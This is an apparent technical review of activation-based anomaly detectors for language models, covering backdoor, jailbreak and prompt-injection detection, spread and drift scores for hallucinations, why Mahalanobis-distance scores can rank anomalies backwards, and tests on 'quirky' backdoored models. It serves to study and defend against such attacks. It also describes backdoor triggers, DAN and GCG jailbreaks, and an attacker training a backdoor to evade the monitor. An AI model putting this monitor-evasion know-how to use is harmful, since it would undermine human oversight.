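4. Combine the z-scores into one Mahalanobis distance, $D = \sqrt{(z-\bar z)^\top P\,(z-\bar z)}$, where $\bar z$ is their mean on clean inputs and $P$ is the inverse of their covariance after Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage.
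5. Raise an alarm if $D$ exceeds a threshold that 10% of the clean calibration inputs would exceed.

The fourth step uses only one number per layer, which gives 28 to 48 numbers per input, depending on the model. It estimates how these numbers vary together from 200 clean inputs, so it avoids much of the data shortage that affects a full covariance of hidden states.

Suppose a small model has three steps between layers, each consisting of two numbers. On clean inputs, the second step has mean (0, 2) and standard deviations 0.5 and 0.25. A new input's second step is (0.54, 2.36), which differs from the mean by 1.08 and 1.44 standard deviations, so $s_2 = \sqrt{1.08^2 + 1.44^2} = 1.8$. If clean inputs score 1.4 on average at this step, with a standard deviation of 0.2, then $z_2 = (1.8 - 1.4)/0.2 = 2$.

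Now suppose that the scores for the second and third steps have a correlation of 0.8 on clean inputs, and that the first is independent of both. Ignoring shrinkage, the squared distance is

$$D^2 = z_1^2 + \frac{z_2^2 + z_3^2 - 1.6\,z_2 z_3}{0.36}$$

If the z-scores are Gaussian, 10% of clean inputs will exceed a threshold of 2.5.

| $z_1, z_2, z_3$ | $D$ | Alarm? |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 2, 2 | 2.11 | No |
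| 0, 2, 0 | 3.33 | Yes |
| 0, −2, 0 | 3.33 | Yes |

The input with two unusual steps passes, while the one with a single unusual step raises an alarm, because the second and third scores usually rise together and an input in which only one rises breaks that pattern. Min and colleagues write that a signal spread over several correlated layers gives a high score even if no single layer stands out. The example shows that this depends on the signal's pattern. If the signal raises the scores in the same way as ordinary variation does, the correlation makes it harder to detect. In the last row, the second step is closer to the clean average than usual, and it still triggers an alarm because $D$ treats unusually low and unusually high scores alike.

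To set the threshold, Min and colleagues leave out each clean input in turn, refit the covariance of the z-scores on the other 199 and score the input they left out. Including that input in the covariance would make it look more normal. However, each input still contributes to the means and standard deviations in steps 2 and 3. For Gaussian data and 200 inputs, I expect a new clean input's layer scores to be about 1% higher than those of the calibration inputs for this reason alone.

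A layer score over 4,096 numbers is about 64, so a 1% shift is 0.64. If the numbers varied independently, the scores of clean inputs would have a standard deviation of only about 0.7, so the shift would be almost one standard deviation. Real activations are correlated, which widens that spread and makes the shift matter less.

On the backdoor tests, the average false positive rate exceeds the 10% target for every base model, which is consistent with such a bias. Min and colleagues attribute the excess to random variation in a small calibration set, but random errors should fall on both sides of the target, and only two of the 56 tests came in below 10%. If the tests shared the same clean inputs, one unlucky sample could also explain why so few rates fell below the target.

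### Backdoors

Min and colleagues tested LCF on 56 backdoored models, combining four base models, two bad behaviours and seven kinds of trigger. The backdoor made the model either insult the user or refuse a harmless request. The triggers included a nonsense word, the phrase "Discussing OpenAI", an unusual sentence structure and an archaic style. Each test used about 200 triggered and 200 clean inputs.

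| Base model | Attacks that pass, all 14 tests | Attacks that pass, headline figure | Clean inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 9.4% | 4.2% | 12.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.9% | 0.9% | 15.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.7% | 0.7% | 14.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 6.8% | 1.3% | 15.6% |

The headline figures leave out two models, one Llama-3 and one Qwen2.5-14B, whose backdoors were not dormant on clean inputs. Both had learned to insult the user when any one of several triggers appeared. About 77% of triggered inputs went undetected on these models, and a different threshold would not have helped much, since even the best single layer had an AUROC of only 0.67. The same attack was much easier to detect on Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2, where 7% and 0% of triggered inputs went undetected.

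The results have no error bars because each test needed a separately trained model. With 200 triggered inputs, a measured miss rate of 0% is still compatible with a true miss rate of about 1.5%.

Combining all layers sometimes works worse than using one. Min and colleagues compared LCF with a version that uses only the third-from-last layer. For one Llama-3 model trained to refuse when several triggers appeared together, LCF missed 30% of attacks, while the single-layer version missed only 0.5%. On Qwen2.5-7B, however, the single-layer version missed 14.2% of attacks on average and 70% for one trigger, while LCF missed an average of 0.9%. Using all layers is therefore safer when you don't know where a backdoor will show up.

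Labelled attacks would help with detection on Llama-3. Min and colleagues trained a small neural network on the layer z-scores, each time holding out one kind of attack for testing. On average, 5.6% of attacks went undetected, compared with 9.4% for LCF. They don't report the network's false positive rate, so it may have caught more attacks partly by flagging more harmless inputs.

An attacker who knows about LCF can also train a backdoor to keep its score low. Min and colleagues tried this on Llama-3 with three triggers, adding the score to the training loss with a weight of 1, 2 or 5. At weight 1, LCF still caught every attack. At weight 2, 15.5% of attacks with the nonsense word evaded it, and at weight 5, 76.5% of attacks with the "Discussing OpenAI" phrase did. Min and colleagues argue that attackers face a natural ceiling because the other two attacks barely improved between weights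 2 and 5, but the 76.5% result is hard to reconcile with that.

### Jailbreaks and plainly worded requests

A jailbreak is a prompt written to get around a model's safety training. Min and colleagues tested three kinds on the original models, which had no backdoors, after calibrating LCF on 200 ordinary instructions. "DAN" prompts tell the model to act as an AI without rules, GCG prompts end in a computer-optimised string of gibberish, and role-play prompts present compliance as a creative exercise. As a control, the researchers sent 100 harmful requests in plain wording.

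| Prompts flagged | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAN | 92% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GCG | 65.5% | 84.5% | 99% | 99% |
| Role-play | 62% | 100% | 94% | 100% |
| Harmful request, plain wording | 27% | 65% | 61% | 92% |
| Clean inputs | 13% | 16.5% | 17% | 22% |

On Llama-3, LCF flags plain harmful requests only about twice as often as clean inputs, so most of the signal comes from the jailbreak's wording. On Qwen2.5-14B, it flags nearly all plain harmful requests, so its high flag rates on jailbreaks are weak evidence that it detects the jailbreak itself. Min and colleagues suggest that the larger model represents harmful content more distinctly, but the requests may instead be flagged because they are unlike the calibration set. The tests don't include harmless role-play or harmless questions with gibberish at the end, which would help separate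 these explanations.

The hidden states contain more information about harmful content than LCF extracts. LLMScan, an earlier detector trained on labelled examples of each attack, reached an AUROC of 0.986 on plain harmful requests to Llama-3, compared with 0.647 for LCF. LLMScan needs 65 to 113 runs of the model per prompt. Its training and test examples also came from the same kind of attack, so the result doesn't show how well it would detect a new kind.

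### Injected instructions

In a prompt injection, the attacker hides an instruction in material the model has to process. Min and colleagues took 100 emails and 100 coding questions from the BIPIA benchmark and made two altered versions of each, one containing an unrelated instruction, such as to reply in a cipher, and the other malicious code. Within each domain, they calibrated on 80 unaltered examples and tested on the remaining 20, repeating this five times so that every example was tested once.

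LCF caught all the text instructions in both domains and all the malicious code in emails on all four models. In coding questions, however, it caught only 43% of the malicious code on Llama-3, at a false positive rate of 17%. It caught 88% on Qwen2.5-7B, 91% on Gemma-2 and 100% on Qwen2.5-14B. Code stands out in an email but not among other code. In one example on Llama-3, a coding question scored 4.24 before the attack and 3.65 after it, so the malicious version looked more normal than the original.

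Every injected prompt is longer than the original, so Min and colleagues checked whether length explained the results for text instructions. In all eight combinations of model and domain, longer additions raised the score less than shorter ones. This makes a simple length effect unlikely, but any odd addition might still raise an alarm. Testing that would require harmless additions of similar length and format.

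The detector also needs a reference set from the same domain as the inputs it monitors. Min and colleagues report that calibration on general instructions does not transfer to emails or coding questions. A detector for an assistant that handles all three would need a separate baseline for each, or one that covers them all.

### Where in the network the signal appears

Min and colleagues describe preliminary evidence that jailbreaks disturb early layers most, prompt injections middle layers and backdoors late layers. Their layer-by-layer results only partly support this. The table shows how often the strongest layer falls in each third of the model, the same division Min and colleagues use for backdoors.

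| Threat | First third | Middle third | Last third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoors (56 tests) | 3 | 19 | 34 |
| Injected text (8 tests) | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Injected code (8 tests) | 1 | 6 | 1 |

Backdoors tend to peak late, but on Llama-3 half of them peak in the middle and only 4 of 14 in the last third. Injected text shows no clear tendency to peak in the middle, though injected code fits the claim better. The paper also labels layers inconsistently, counting layer 9 of Llama-3 as early for backdoors but as middle for injected text. The comparison between threats is rough because the paper picks the strongest layer by highest AUROC for backdoors and by largest rise in z-score for injections.

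Deviations were largest in layers 0 to 5 for GCG and DAN jailbreak prompts, layers 3 to 12 for role-play jailbreaks, and layers 12 to 23 for plain harmful requests. This fits the idea that strange wording affects earlier layers and unusual content affects later ones. The results support monitoring all layers, but the depth of an anomaly does not reliably indicate the kind of attack.

### Spread and drift within an answer

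LCF does poorly at predicting false answers. Min and colleagues tested it on 817 questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, where its AUROC was between 0.48 and 0.58 across three models. They argue that a wrong answer needn't come from an unusual prompt, and that the error may become visible only as the model writes.

*D²HScore* (Ding, Zhu and colleagues, 2025, preprint) looks at the answer instead. Its score is the mean of two normalised parts, spread and drift. Spread is the average distance of the answer's tokens from their mean at each layer, averaged over all layers. Drift measures how far the mean hidden state moves from one layer to the next, using only the tokens that receive the most attention from the answer's last token. The score needs no reference set of normal answers, though normalisation still requires a collection of answers to set the scale.

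A low score is supposed to indicate a hallucination, which here means any answer that doesn't match the correct one. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the AUROC ranged from 0.62 on Llama2-7B to 0.74 on Qwen1.5-7B. The best result was 0.985, on reading-comprehension questions with a version of Llama-8B trained on the outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. On general-knowledge questions, the score came second on two of the four models listed, although Ding and colleagues claim that it consistently beats all the alternatives.

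In D²HScore, Ding and colleagues treat little movement between layers as a sign of error, whereas in TV Score, Wang and colleagues treat large changes as a sign of an unfamiliar problem. Both can be right, since the scores have different targets and measure movement differently. Without labelled examples from the intended use, however, an operator cannot directly check which direction applies. Saghir also retested D²HScore on length-matched texts.

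## Why a distance score can rank anomalies backwards

Like TV Score and D²HScore, a detector based on Mahalanobis distance depends on an assumption about direction. It assumes that anomalies lie farther from the reference mean than normal inputs do. In a 2026 preprint, Saghir, an independent researcher, tested this assumption on five open models with 360 million to 4 billion parameters. It held for spam but failed for hate speech and irony.

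### Nine features and a fixed direction

Saghir reduces the trajectory across layers to nine numbers. Several of them use the cosine similarity between a token's hidden states at neighbouring layers, which is 1 if the vector keeps its direction and 0 if it turns by 90 degrees. The average over all $T$ tokens except the last is

$$c_l = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\cos\big(h_l^t,\, h_{l+1}^t\big)$$

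The nine features are:

- the mean and minimum of $c_l$ over all layers, and its value one-sixth of the way through the model;
- the average of $1-c_l$ over the last third of the layers, and the ratio of that average to the same average over the first third;
- the slope and the standard deviation, across layers, of how much the hidden states of different tokens vary;
- the average cosine similarity between the outputs of a layer's two parts (attention, which combines information from several tokens, and the multilayer perceptron, which processes each token separately), and the change in attention's share of their combined size from the first third of the layers to the last.

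The anomaly score is the Mahalanobis distance of these nine numbers from a reference set of 200 to 250 normal inputs. This gives more than 20 reference inputs per dimension, so a shortage of data is much less of a concern here than with full hidden states. Before computing the distance, Saghir standardises each feature on the reference set, then adds 0.001 to the diagonal of the covariance matrix for stability.

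The four original tasks were to detect toxic chatbot conversations (the ToxicChat dataset), jailbreak prompts, hate speech on Twitter and spam text messages. Saghir chose the nine features from 21 candidates using 200 normal and 200 anomalous development examples per task. He removed one feature at a time, keeping the set that best separated normal from anomalous examples. During this search, either a higher or a lower score could indicate an anomaly. The development results are therefore exploratory. For confirmation, he used held-out examples from the same four sources. In every evaluation, a larger distance counts as more anomalous.

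### How much of the signal is length

In the development data, toxic conversations and spam messages are on average 2.3 times as long as the normal inputs, and jailbreak prompts are 3.3 times as long. Only the hateful tweets have the same average length as the normal inputs. A score that mostly reflects length would therefore appear to detect anomalies well on three of these four tasks. Work on hallucinations has the same problem. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that answer length often detects errors as well as more sophisticated methods do.

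To control for length, Saghir sorts a task's inputs by token count into up to ten bins of about equal size and draws the same number of normal and anomalous inputs from each bin. If a bin holds 30 normal messages and 5 spam messages, he keeps all the spam and 5 random normal messages. He drops any bin with only one kind of input. He computes the AUROC over the remaining inputs and averages it over five random draws. The table shows development results for Qwen3-0.6B, his main model, before and after matching.

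| Task | Adapted D²HScore | Adapted TV Score | Nine-feature distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic conversations | 0.678 → 0.504 | 0.311 → 0.411 | 0.419 → 0.420 |
| Jailbreaks | 0.836 → 0.455 | 0.300 → 0.533 | 0.765 → 0.850 |
| Hate speech | 0.551 → 0.514 | 0.395 → 0.415 | 0.379 → 0.395 |
| Spam | 0.919 → 0.530 | 0.528 → 0.805 | 0.828 → 0.848 |

The adapted D²HScore appears to detect spam very well when message lengths vary, but it is barely better than chance when the lengths are similar. Length differences can also hide a signal, as they do for the adapted TV Score on the same messages. These results don't test either method as designed, because both were meant to score a model's answers and Saghir applied them to the input text. He also skipped the fine-tuning on normal data that was part of the original TV Score method.

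Matching discards a lot of data. For the nine-feature distance, Saghir keeps 91% of the valid inputs for hate speech, 65% for toxic conversation, 43% for jailbreaks and 30% for spam, where 59 spam and 59 normal messages remain. The matched result applies to lengths that both groups share and may not hold for very long spam or very short normal messages. If spam is longer in deployment, an operator would see a result closer to 0.919 than to 0.530. But counting tokens might then work nearly as well, and a spammer could evade the detector by writing shorter messages.

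Lengths can still differ slightly within a bin. These differences don't seem to matter much here, since varying the number of bins between 5 and 20 changed the nine-feature AUROC by at most 0.021 on any task.

The lengths of the reference examples matter too. *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts* (2026) examines a detector that compares the last token's hidden state with its nearest neighbours among 100 reference vectors. In tests on hallucinated answers, separation was nearly perfect for inputs of up to 256 tokens. For inputs of 257 to 1,000 tokens, the AUROC was 0.853 once the reference set included longer examples. Above 1,000 tokens, using separate reference sets for short and long inputs raised the AUROC only from 0.556 to 0.607. The audit attributes this to one vector retaining too little of a passage thousands of tokens long.

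### Informative features with a reversed ranking

The reversals on toxic conversations and hate speech remain after length matching. To test whether the features contain any information about these categories, Saghir trained a linear classifier on the same nine features, using labelled development examples from both tasks, and compared it with the distance score on length-matched confirmation data. He later added tests on two new sources, Civil Comments (a collection of online comments rated for toxicity) and a set of ironic and non-ironic tweets. The irony test uses a separate classifier trained on other tweets from the same collection.

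| Test data | Labelled classifier | Distance score | 95% interval for distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic conversations | 0.656 | 0.457 | 0.374–0.540 |
| Hate speech | 0.644 | 0.444 | 0.405–0.492 |
| Civil Comments | 0.555 | 0.467 | 0.448–0.487 |
| Irony | 0.614 | 0.435 | 0.396–0.474 |

On hate speech, the distance score ranks the groups backwards even though the features carry some information. The classifier isn't good there either. On toxic conversations, the interval for the distance score includes chance, so it is unclear from the confirmation data whether the reversal on that dataset is real.

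Saghir also trained a flexible classifier on the same labels with the distance as its only input. It reached 0.537 on toxic conversations and 0.547 on hate speech. Much of the useful information therefore seems to lie in the direction of an input's deviation from the reference mean, which a distance doesn't capture.

In the Civil Comments test, Saghir treated comments with a toxicity rating of at most 0.10 as normal and those with at least 0.80 as anomalous. A first run on validation data gave an AUROC of 0.478, with an interval that included chance. He then doubled the number of test comments to 1,000 per group, kept the features, direction and criteria fixed, and got 0.467. The reversal is statistically clear but small, and without length matching the AUROC is 0.496, which is practically chance.

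For irony, he fixed both the method and an alternative score, the average distance to the ten nearest reference inputs, before extracting any test features. The alternative score also reversed, at 0.415, so the problem isn't specific to a null model with a single mean and covariance.

The way Saghir selected the features doesn't explain the reversals either. When he repeated the selection without the test task, the AUROC was 0.430 for toxic conversations and 0.431 for hate speech, but 0.777 for jailbreaks and 0.818 for spam. Across five models and four tasks, 19 of the 20 AUROCs were on the same side of chance as in the original results, and the other was exactly 0.500. These checks reuse the same four datasets, so they add little evidence about other kinds of anomaly.

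Ten further evaluations show no significant reversal. Saghir assembled them afterwards from data he had already processed. Five had intervals entirely above chance:

- DBpedia, 0.792
- prompt injections, 0.711
- AG News, 0.687
- JailbreakBench, 0.623
- Amazon reviews, 0.566

The other five were inconclusive. Two of them, on offensive and toxic text, had estimates below 0.5, and another retained only 14 examples per group after matching. Backward rankings thus occur with particular kinds of anomaly, and an operator who tested only on prompt injections and news topics would not notice them.

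### A farther centre and a tighter cluster

In all four original tasks, the centre of the anomalous group lies farther from the reference mean than the centre of the normal group, in both development and confirmation data. A reversal in these tasks therefore can't be explained by the anomalous group being centred closer to the reference mean.

To see how both can be true, take any group of inputs with centre $\nu$ and covariance $C$, and let $\mu$ be the reference mean. Each input's deviation from the reference mean has two parts, $z - \mu = (z-\nu) + (\nu-\mu)$. Squaring the distance produces a term for each part and a cross term. The cross term averages to zero, because the deviations from a group's own centre cancel out. If $P$ is the inverse of the reference covariance, the mean squared distance is

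$$\mathbb{E}[D^2] = (\nu-\mu)^\top P\,(\nu-\mu) + \mathrm{tr}(PC)$$

The first term measures how far the group's centre lies from the reference mean. The second measures the group's spread relative to the reference set's spread, summed over all directions. The formula holds whether or not the group is Gaussian.

In one dimension, the mean squared distance from 0 is the squared mean plus the variance. Suppose normal inputs are Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and anomalies are Gaussian with mean 0.3 and standard deviation 0.5. The mean squared distance from 0 is then 1 for normal inputs and $0.3^2 + 0.5^2 = 0.34$ for anomalies. The anomalies are centred farther from 0, but most lie close to their centre, while many normal inputs lie above 1 or below −1.

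We can also compute the AUROC. An anomaly $y$ has a greater distance than a normal input $x$ when $|y| > |x|$, which happens exactly when $y-x$ and $y+x$ have the same sign. Both are Gaussian with mean 0.3 and variance 1.25, and their correlation is $(0.25-1)/1.25 = -0.6$. The probability that they have the same sign is about 0.34, so the score ranks anomalies backwards in roughly two out of three pairs. (It's a coincidence that this number matches the anomalies' mean squared distance.)

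The averages don't always predict the ranking. If we move the anomalies' centre to 0.8, their mean squared distance is 0.89, still below 1, but the AUROC is about 0.54, above the 0.5 expected by chance.

The next table applies the formula to Saghir's data. The first three columns give the value for anomalies minus the value for normal inputs. For scale, a normal input with nine features has an expected squared distance of about 9.

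| Test data | Centre | Spread | Total | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic conversations | +0.73 | −2.44 | −1.70 | 0.457 |
| Hate speech | +0.38 | −2.08 | −1.69 | 0.444 |
| Civil Comments | +0.18 | −0.53 | −0.35 | 0.467 |
| Irony | +0.27 | −1.75 | −1.48 | 0.435 |
| Jailbreaks | +4.06 | −1.08 | +2.99 | 0.657 |
| Spam | +5.09 | +4.34 | +9.42 | 0.742 |

In the first four rows, the anomalies' centre is only slightly farther out, and their tighter spread lowers their scores more than this shift raises them. Jailbreak prompts are also more tightly clustered than normal prompts, but their centre is so much farther away that they still score higher. The jailbreak result has another weakness, because the two sets of prompts come from different collections and the detector may partly pick up the difference in source.

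Saghir then matched the anomalies' spread to that of the normal inputs. He multiplied every anomalous feature vector's distance from the centre of its group by the same factor, leaving the centre and all the normal inputs unchanged. In the one-dimensional example, the factor is 2, and the AUROC rises from 0.34 to 0.51.

| Test data | Factor | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic conversations | 1.16 | 0.457 | 0.572 |
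| Hate speech | 1.12 | 0.444 | 0.545 |
| Civil Comments | 1.03 | 0.467 | 0.488 |
| Jailbreaks | 1.09 | 0.657 | 0.685 |
| Spam | 0.79 | 0.742 | 0.636 |

Spam detection gets worse because spam's wide spread had made it easier to detect. On Civil Comments, the anomalies end up with a larger mean squared distance than the normal comments, but the AUROC is still below 0.5. The changes for Civil Comments and jailbreaks could be due to chance.

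This is good evidence that spread affects the ranking. It doesn't fix the score, because the procedure requires knowing which inputs are anomalous, and some of the shifted feature vectors may not correspond to any possible text. It also doesn't explain why the anomalies cluster. One plausible reason is that hateful tweets are a narrower category than all other tweets, but Saghir didn't test this and leaves open whether the cause is the language, the way the data were collected or the model's processing.

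### The same reversal in images and brain recordings

Researchers first found this problem in image models. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained a model to estimate the probability density of images, using CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles. They then tested it on photographs of house numbers from the SVHN dataset, which it should have rated as improbable. It rated them as more probable than new CIFAR-10 photographs, with scores of 2.39 and 3.46 bits per dimension respectively, where lower means more probable. *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (2026) reports an AUROC below 0.10 for models of the same type on this pair of datasets.

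Two other types of model gave the same result, and averaging five separately trained models didn't help. The reversal occurred in only one direction, since a model trained on house numbers didn't assign higher likelihoods to CIFAR-10 images.

Nalisnick and colleagues attribute this to a difference in variance. The two datasets have roughly the same average pixel values, but the house-number images vary less. Near its peak the log-density curves downwards, so if two groups are centred there, the one with less variance gets the higher average. They checked this by making images greyer, which shrinks the variance of the pixel values, and the model assigned the greyer images higher probability. Their derivation uses an approximation around the mean and assumes equal centres, and they worked it out fully only for a simplified version of their model. Saghir's decomposition shows that a reversal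 can occur even if the anomalies' centre is farther out.

*The Signal in the Noise* (2026) summarises three competing explanations for backwards rankings. The first is that the region of highest density can lie outside the "typical set", the region that contains nearly all the samples. *SCOPED* (2025) gives the example of a Gaussian with equal variance in every direction. Its density is highest at the mean, but in high dimensions almost all samples lie in a thin shell far from the mean. A distance detector would give the most normal possible score to an input exactly at the mean, where normal inputs almost never occur. The second explanation is that the models estimate the density badly. The third is that low-level features shared by different datasets dominate the density. These explanations concern density models of images, and the evidence doesn't show which of them, if any, applies to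 language model activations.

A recent medical example shows that a stronger disturbance can make the ranking worse. In *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments*, Bomatter and Gouk (2026) altered EEG recordings and computed Mahalanobis distances on a classifier's activations. When they removed activity below 2 Hz, the AUROC was 0.348 on one hospital dataset and 0.263 on the other. When they removed everything below 8 Hz, it fell to 0.285 and 0.153. Yet the same detector reached 0.851 and 0.925 when they changed the reference electrode. They also trained a density model on the recordings, and it assigned the highest probability to completely flat segments.

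### Choosing the sign

Reversing the sign of the distance score would raise the AUROC on hate speech from 0.444 to 0.556, but discovering that the ranking is backwards requires labelled anomalies. Saghir therefore calls a detector semi-supervised if its sign comes from labelled validation data. Choosing each task's sign this way raised the average confirmation AUROC over the four original tasks from 0.575 to 0.625.

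Using the test data itself to choose the sign is worse, because the result can then never fall below 0.5. It measures how well the score separates the groups but does not show whether the detector would have worked.

A single sign for the score also can't work for every anomaly. Reversing the nine-feature distance to catch hate speech would lower its result on spam from 0.742 to 0.258. An operator who wants one alarm for both would have to know which one an input is likely to be before interpreting its score.

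Another option is to flag inputs whose distance is unusually small or large, as LCF does with its layer scores. Saghir tried a version of this by fitting the mean and covariance on half of the reference set, estimating how common each distance was on the other half, and treating rare distances as anomalous.

| Data | Larger distance is anomalous | Rare distance is anomalous |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic conversations | 0.437 | 0.455 |
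| Hate speech | 0.406 | 0.494 |
| Civil Comments | 0.468 | 0.502 |
| Jailbreaks | 0.748 | 0.666 |
| Spam | 0.831 | 0.691 |

Subtracting the reference mean from each feature vector and then dividing the result by its length requires no labelled anomalies. However, it only brings the tasks that were ranked backwards closer to chance, and it makes detection much worse on the others. On Civil Comments, it raised the AUROC from 0.467 to 0.521, with an interval that still included chance.

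Other scores also fail on some tasks. In the development data, perplexity ranked toxic conversations correctly (0.591) but reversed spam (0.298), because spam was generally easier for the model to predict than ordinary messages. In the confirmation data, a nearest-neighbour score on the final layer's hidden states reached 0.891 on spam, better than the nine trajectory features, but only 0.302 on toxic conversations. It also beat the trajectory features on all six additional datasets of news topics and user requests (0.904 to 0.681 on AG News, for example), so tracking activations across layers gave no advantage over using the final layer alone for changes of topic like these.

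## Tests on models trained to behave anomalously

Spam and hate speech differ from ordinary messages in their content, so a detector can flag them without picking up anything unusual in the model's processing. To test for unusual processing, researchers need to know which inputs it occurs on, so they fine-tune a model to behave differently when a certain cue, called a backdoor trigger, appears in the prompt. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, 2026) explain that researchers use backdoored models because no one can reliably obtain models that reason abnormally or deceptively in natural settings.

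### Quirky models

In December 2023, the research group EleutherAI introduced "quirky" models, which are trained to answer correctly for Alice and by a flawed rule for Bob. Johnston and colleagues later trained models of the same kind, but the original ones used only those two names. In the addition task, Bob adds one to the first digit of every sum, so the model should call "12 + 14 = 36" true for Bob and false for Alice. Other tasks ask about city populations, science or the sentiment of a text.

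The researchers fit a detector only on Alice prompts with easy questions, then test whether it separates Alice prompts from Bob prompts on hard ones. They change the difficulty to see how well detectors work when normal inputs differ from the reference set. In a later research update, EleutherAI reports an average AUROC of 0.95 for the original experiments, and close to 0.99 on tasks where the models had learned the quirk strongly.

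Every reference prompt in these experiments contained the word "Alice", so a detector could do well just by flagging prompts without it. Johnston and colleagues therefore created 16 Alice-like and 16 Bob-like names. The new reference set used four Alice-like names and the easiest quarter of the questions, while the test set used the other twelve names from each group and the hardest quarter. All the test names were unfamiliar, so unfamiliarity was no longer a clue. On Mistral 7B, the Mahalanobis distance did no better with the extra names on any task except modular addition, and often did much worse.

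Performance also dropped significantly for EleutherAI's original method, which trains a probe at each layer to predict the model's answer on Alice's easy questions, then looks for unusual probe outputs. EleutherAI had hoped this method would be less affected, because a good probe should ignore the name.

Even with the extra names, a detector may pick up which group a name belongs to instead of the flawed rule. But detection doesn't seem to rely on wrong answers, since on Mistral the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.828 on questions where Alice and Bob give the same answer and 0.790 where they differ.

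### Features, scores and access to test data

Besides activations, Johnston and colleagues used attribution estimates, which measure how much each part of the model contributes to the answer. They take one attention head with output $a$ and ask what would happen if its average output $\bar a$ replaced it. If $m$ is the difference between the model's scores for "Yes" and "No", the estimated effect is

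$$\Delta m \approx (\bar a - a)^\top \nabla_a m$$

The gradient $\nabla_a m$ gives the change in $m$ per unit change in the head's output, so the researchers don't have to rerun the model for every head. A third set of features, "probe shift", estimates how replacing a head's output would affect a probe that predicts the model's answer from an intermediate layer.

They scored these features with the Mahalanobis distance or the local outlier factor, which compares how isolated a point is with how isolated its neighbours are. Both are online methods, meaning that they use only the trusted reference set and can judge each new input as it arrives. Offline methods also use the whole test set, without labels saying which inputs are anomalous. They suit a review of past conversations, whereas an alarm that has to catch the first incident must work online. (EleutherAI's second update describes the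 offline setting differently, with access to easy quirky examples.)

The best offline score, quantum entropy, first rescales the activations so that the trusted set has equal variance in every direction. It then finds the direction in which the test set varies most and combines the distance along it with the Mahalanobis distance. When many Bob prompts differ from Alice prompts in the same way, they increase the test set's variance in one direction. This step would help much less if every anomaly were of a different kind.

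The table shows average AUROCs over the tasks, with scores combined across layers.

| Features and score | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Activations, Mahalanobis (online) | 0.816 | 0.741 |
| Activations, local outlier factor (online) | 0.846 | 0.762 |
| Attribution, local outlier factor (online) | 0.850 | 0.730 |
| Probe shift, local outlier factor (online) | 0.852 | 0.737 |
| Activations, quantum entropy (offline) | 0.936 | 0.791 |

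Small differences between these results mean little. EleutherAI's first update reports 0.871 for the Mahalanobis distance on Mistral, the best result for an online method at the time. Using the test data doesn't guarantee a better result, since two other offline methods scored only 0.828 and 0.778 on Mistral.

### No detector worked on every task

Results differ widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. The next table gives the mean AUROC over the online detectors and the AUROC of the best one. Johnston and colleagues chose the best detector using the test results, so an operator couldn't count on picking it in advance.

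| Task | Mistral, mean | Mistral, best | Llama, mean | Llama, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.864 | 1.000 | 0.932 | 1.000 |
| Squaring | 0.962 | 0.976 | 0.971 | 1.000 |
| City population | 0.909 | 0.987 | 0.494 | 0.581 |
| Hemisphere of a city | 0.804 | 0.952 | 0.524 | 0.583 |
| Does one sentence imply another? | 0.736 | 0.957 | 0.529 | 0.558 |
| Sentiment | 0.488 | 0.760 | 0.528 | 0.741 |
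| Science questions | 0.524 | 0.642 | 0.415 | 0.572 |

Detectors did well on arithmetic with both models, but on Llama they were mostly close to chance on the other tasks. This is partly because Llama hardly learned the quirk on the hemisphere, sentence and science tasks, so there was little to detect. Johnston and colleagues write that they excluded such cases, but their Llama averages match the mean over all ten tasks. Without these three tasks, the average for the Mahalanobis distance rises from 0.741 to 0.857.

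Llama did learn the quirk on the population and sentiment tasks, so the Mahalanobis distance's low scores there, 0.491 and 0.541, are real detection failures. EleutherAI concluded that models can develop practically important anomalous behaviour that its methods don't reliably detect.

The science questions were also unintentionally imbalanced, with "true" the correct answer for over 99% of the easy questions and "false" for over 99% of the hard ones. Normal inputs therefore changed drastically between calibration and testing, which probably made detection harder. But Alice's answers reversed similarly in the population task, and most detectors still did well on that task with Mistral.

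A better predictor of success was how far apart the hidden states for Alice and Bob were. For one layer, EleutherAI measured this separation as

$$S = \frac{\|\mu_{\text{Alice}} - \mu_{\text{Bob}}\|^2}{\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma)}$$

where the numerator is the squared distance between the two groups' mean hidden states and the denominator is the total variance of all test inputs. If the means are 1 unit apart and the total variance is 100, $S$ is 0.01. No Mahalanobis detector performed well below about 0.01, and few performed badly above 0.1. Llama had less separation than Mistral. Computing $S$ requires knowing which prompts are anomalous, so it can explain a failure but can't warn an operator beforehand. The separation of the model's outputs was only weakly related to it ($R^2 = 0.09$), so clearly different answers don't imply clearly different hidden states.

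### More elaborate features

Detectors sometimes work on attribution estimates when they fail on activations. On the sentence task with Mistral, the local outlier factor scored 0.957 with attribution and 0.513 with activations. On sentiment with Llama, probe shift scored 0.741. But attribution did worse than activations on most tasks, and combining the two didn't help. In EleutherAI's first update, the combined features averaged 0.850 on Mistral, against 0.871 for activations alone.

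EleutherAI then tried modelling Llama's activations with a normalising flow and a sparse autoencoder, both of which are learned. A normalising flow is an invertible function that maps a complicated distribution to a simple one, and it might capture patterns that a mean and covariance miss. A sparse autoencoder rewrites each activation as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. One of the anomaly scores based on the autoencoder counts the active features that never appeared in the trusted set.

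The Mahalanobis distance averaged 0.737 after the flow, compared with 0.741 on ordinary activations. The count of new features also averaged 0.737, but the flow's own probability estimate gave only 0.581. EleutherAI had trained the flow on the original Llama, so fine-tuning or the prompt format may have moved normal activations away from those the flow was trained on.

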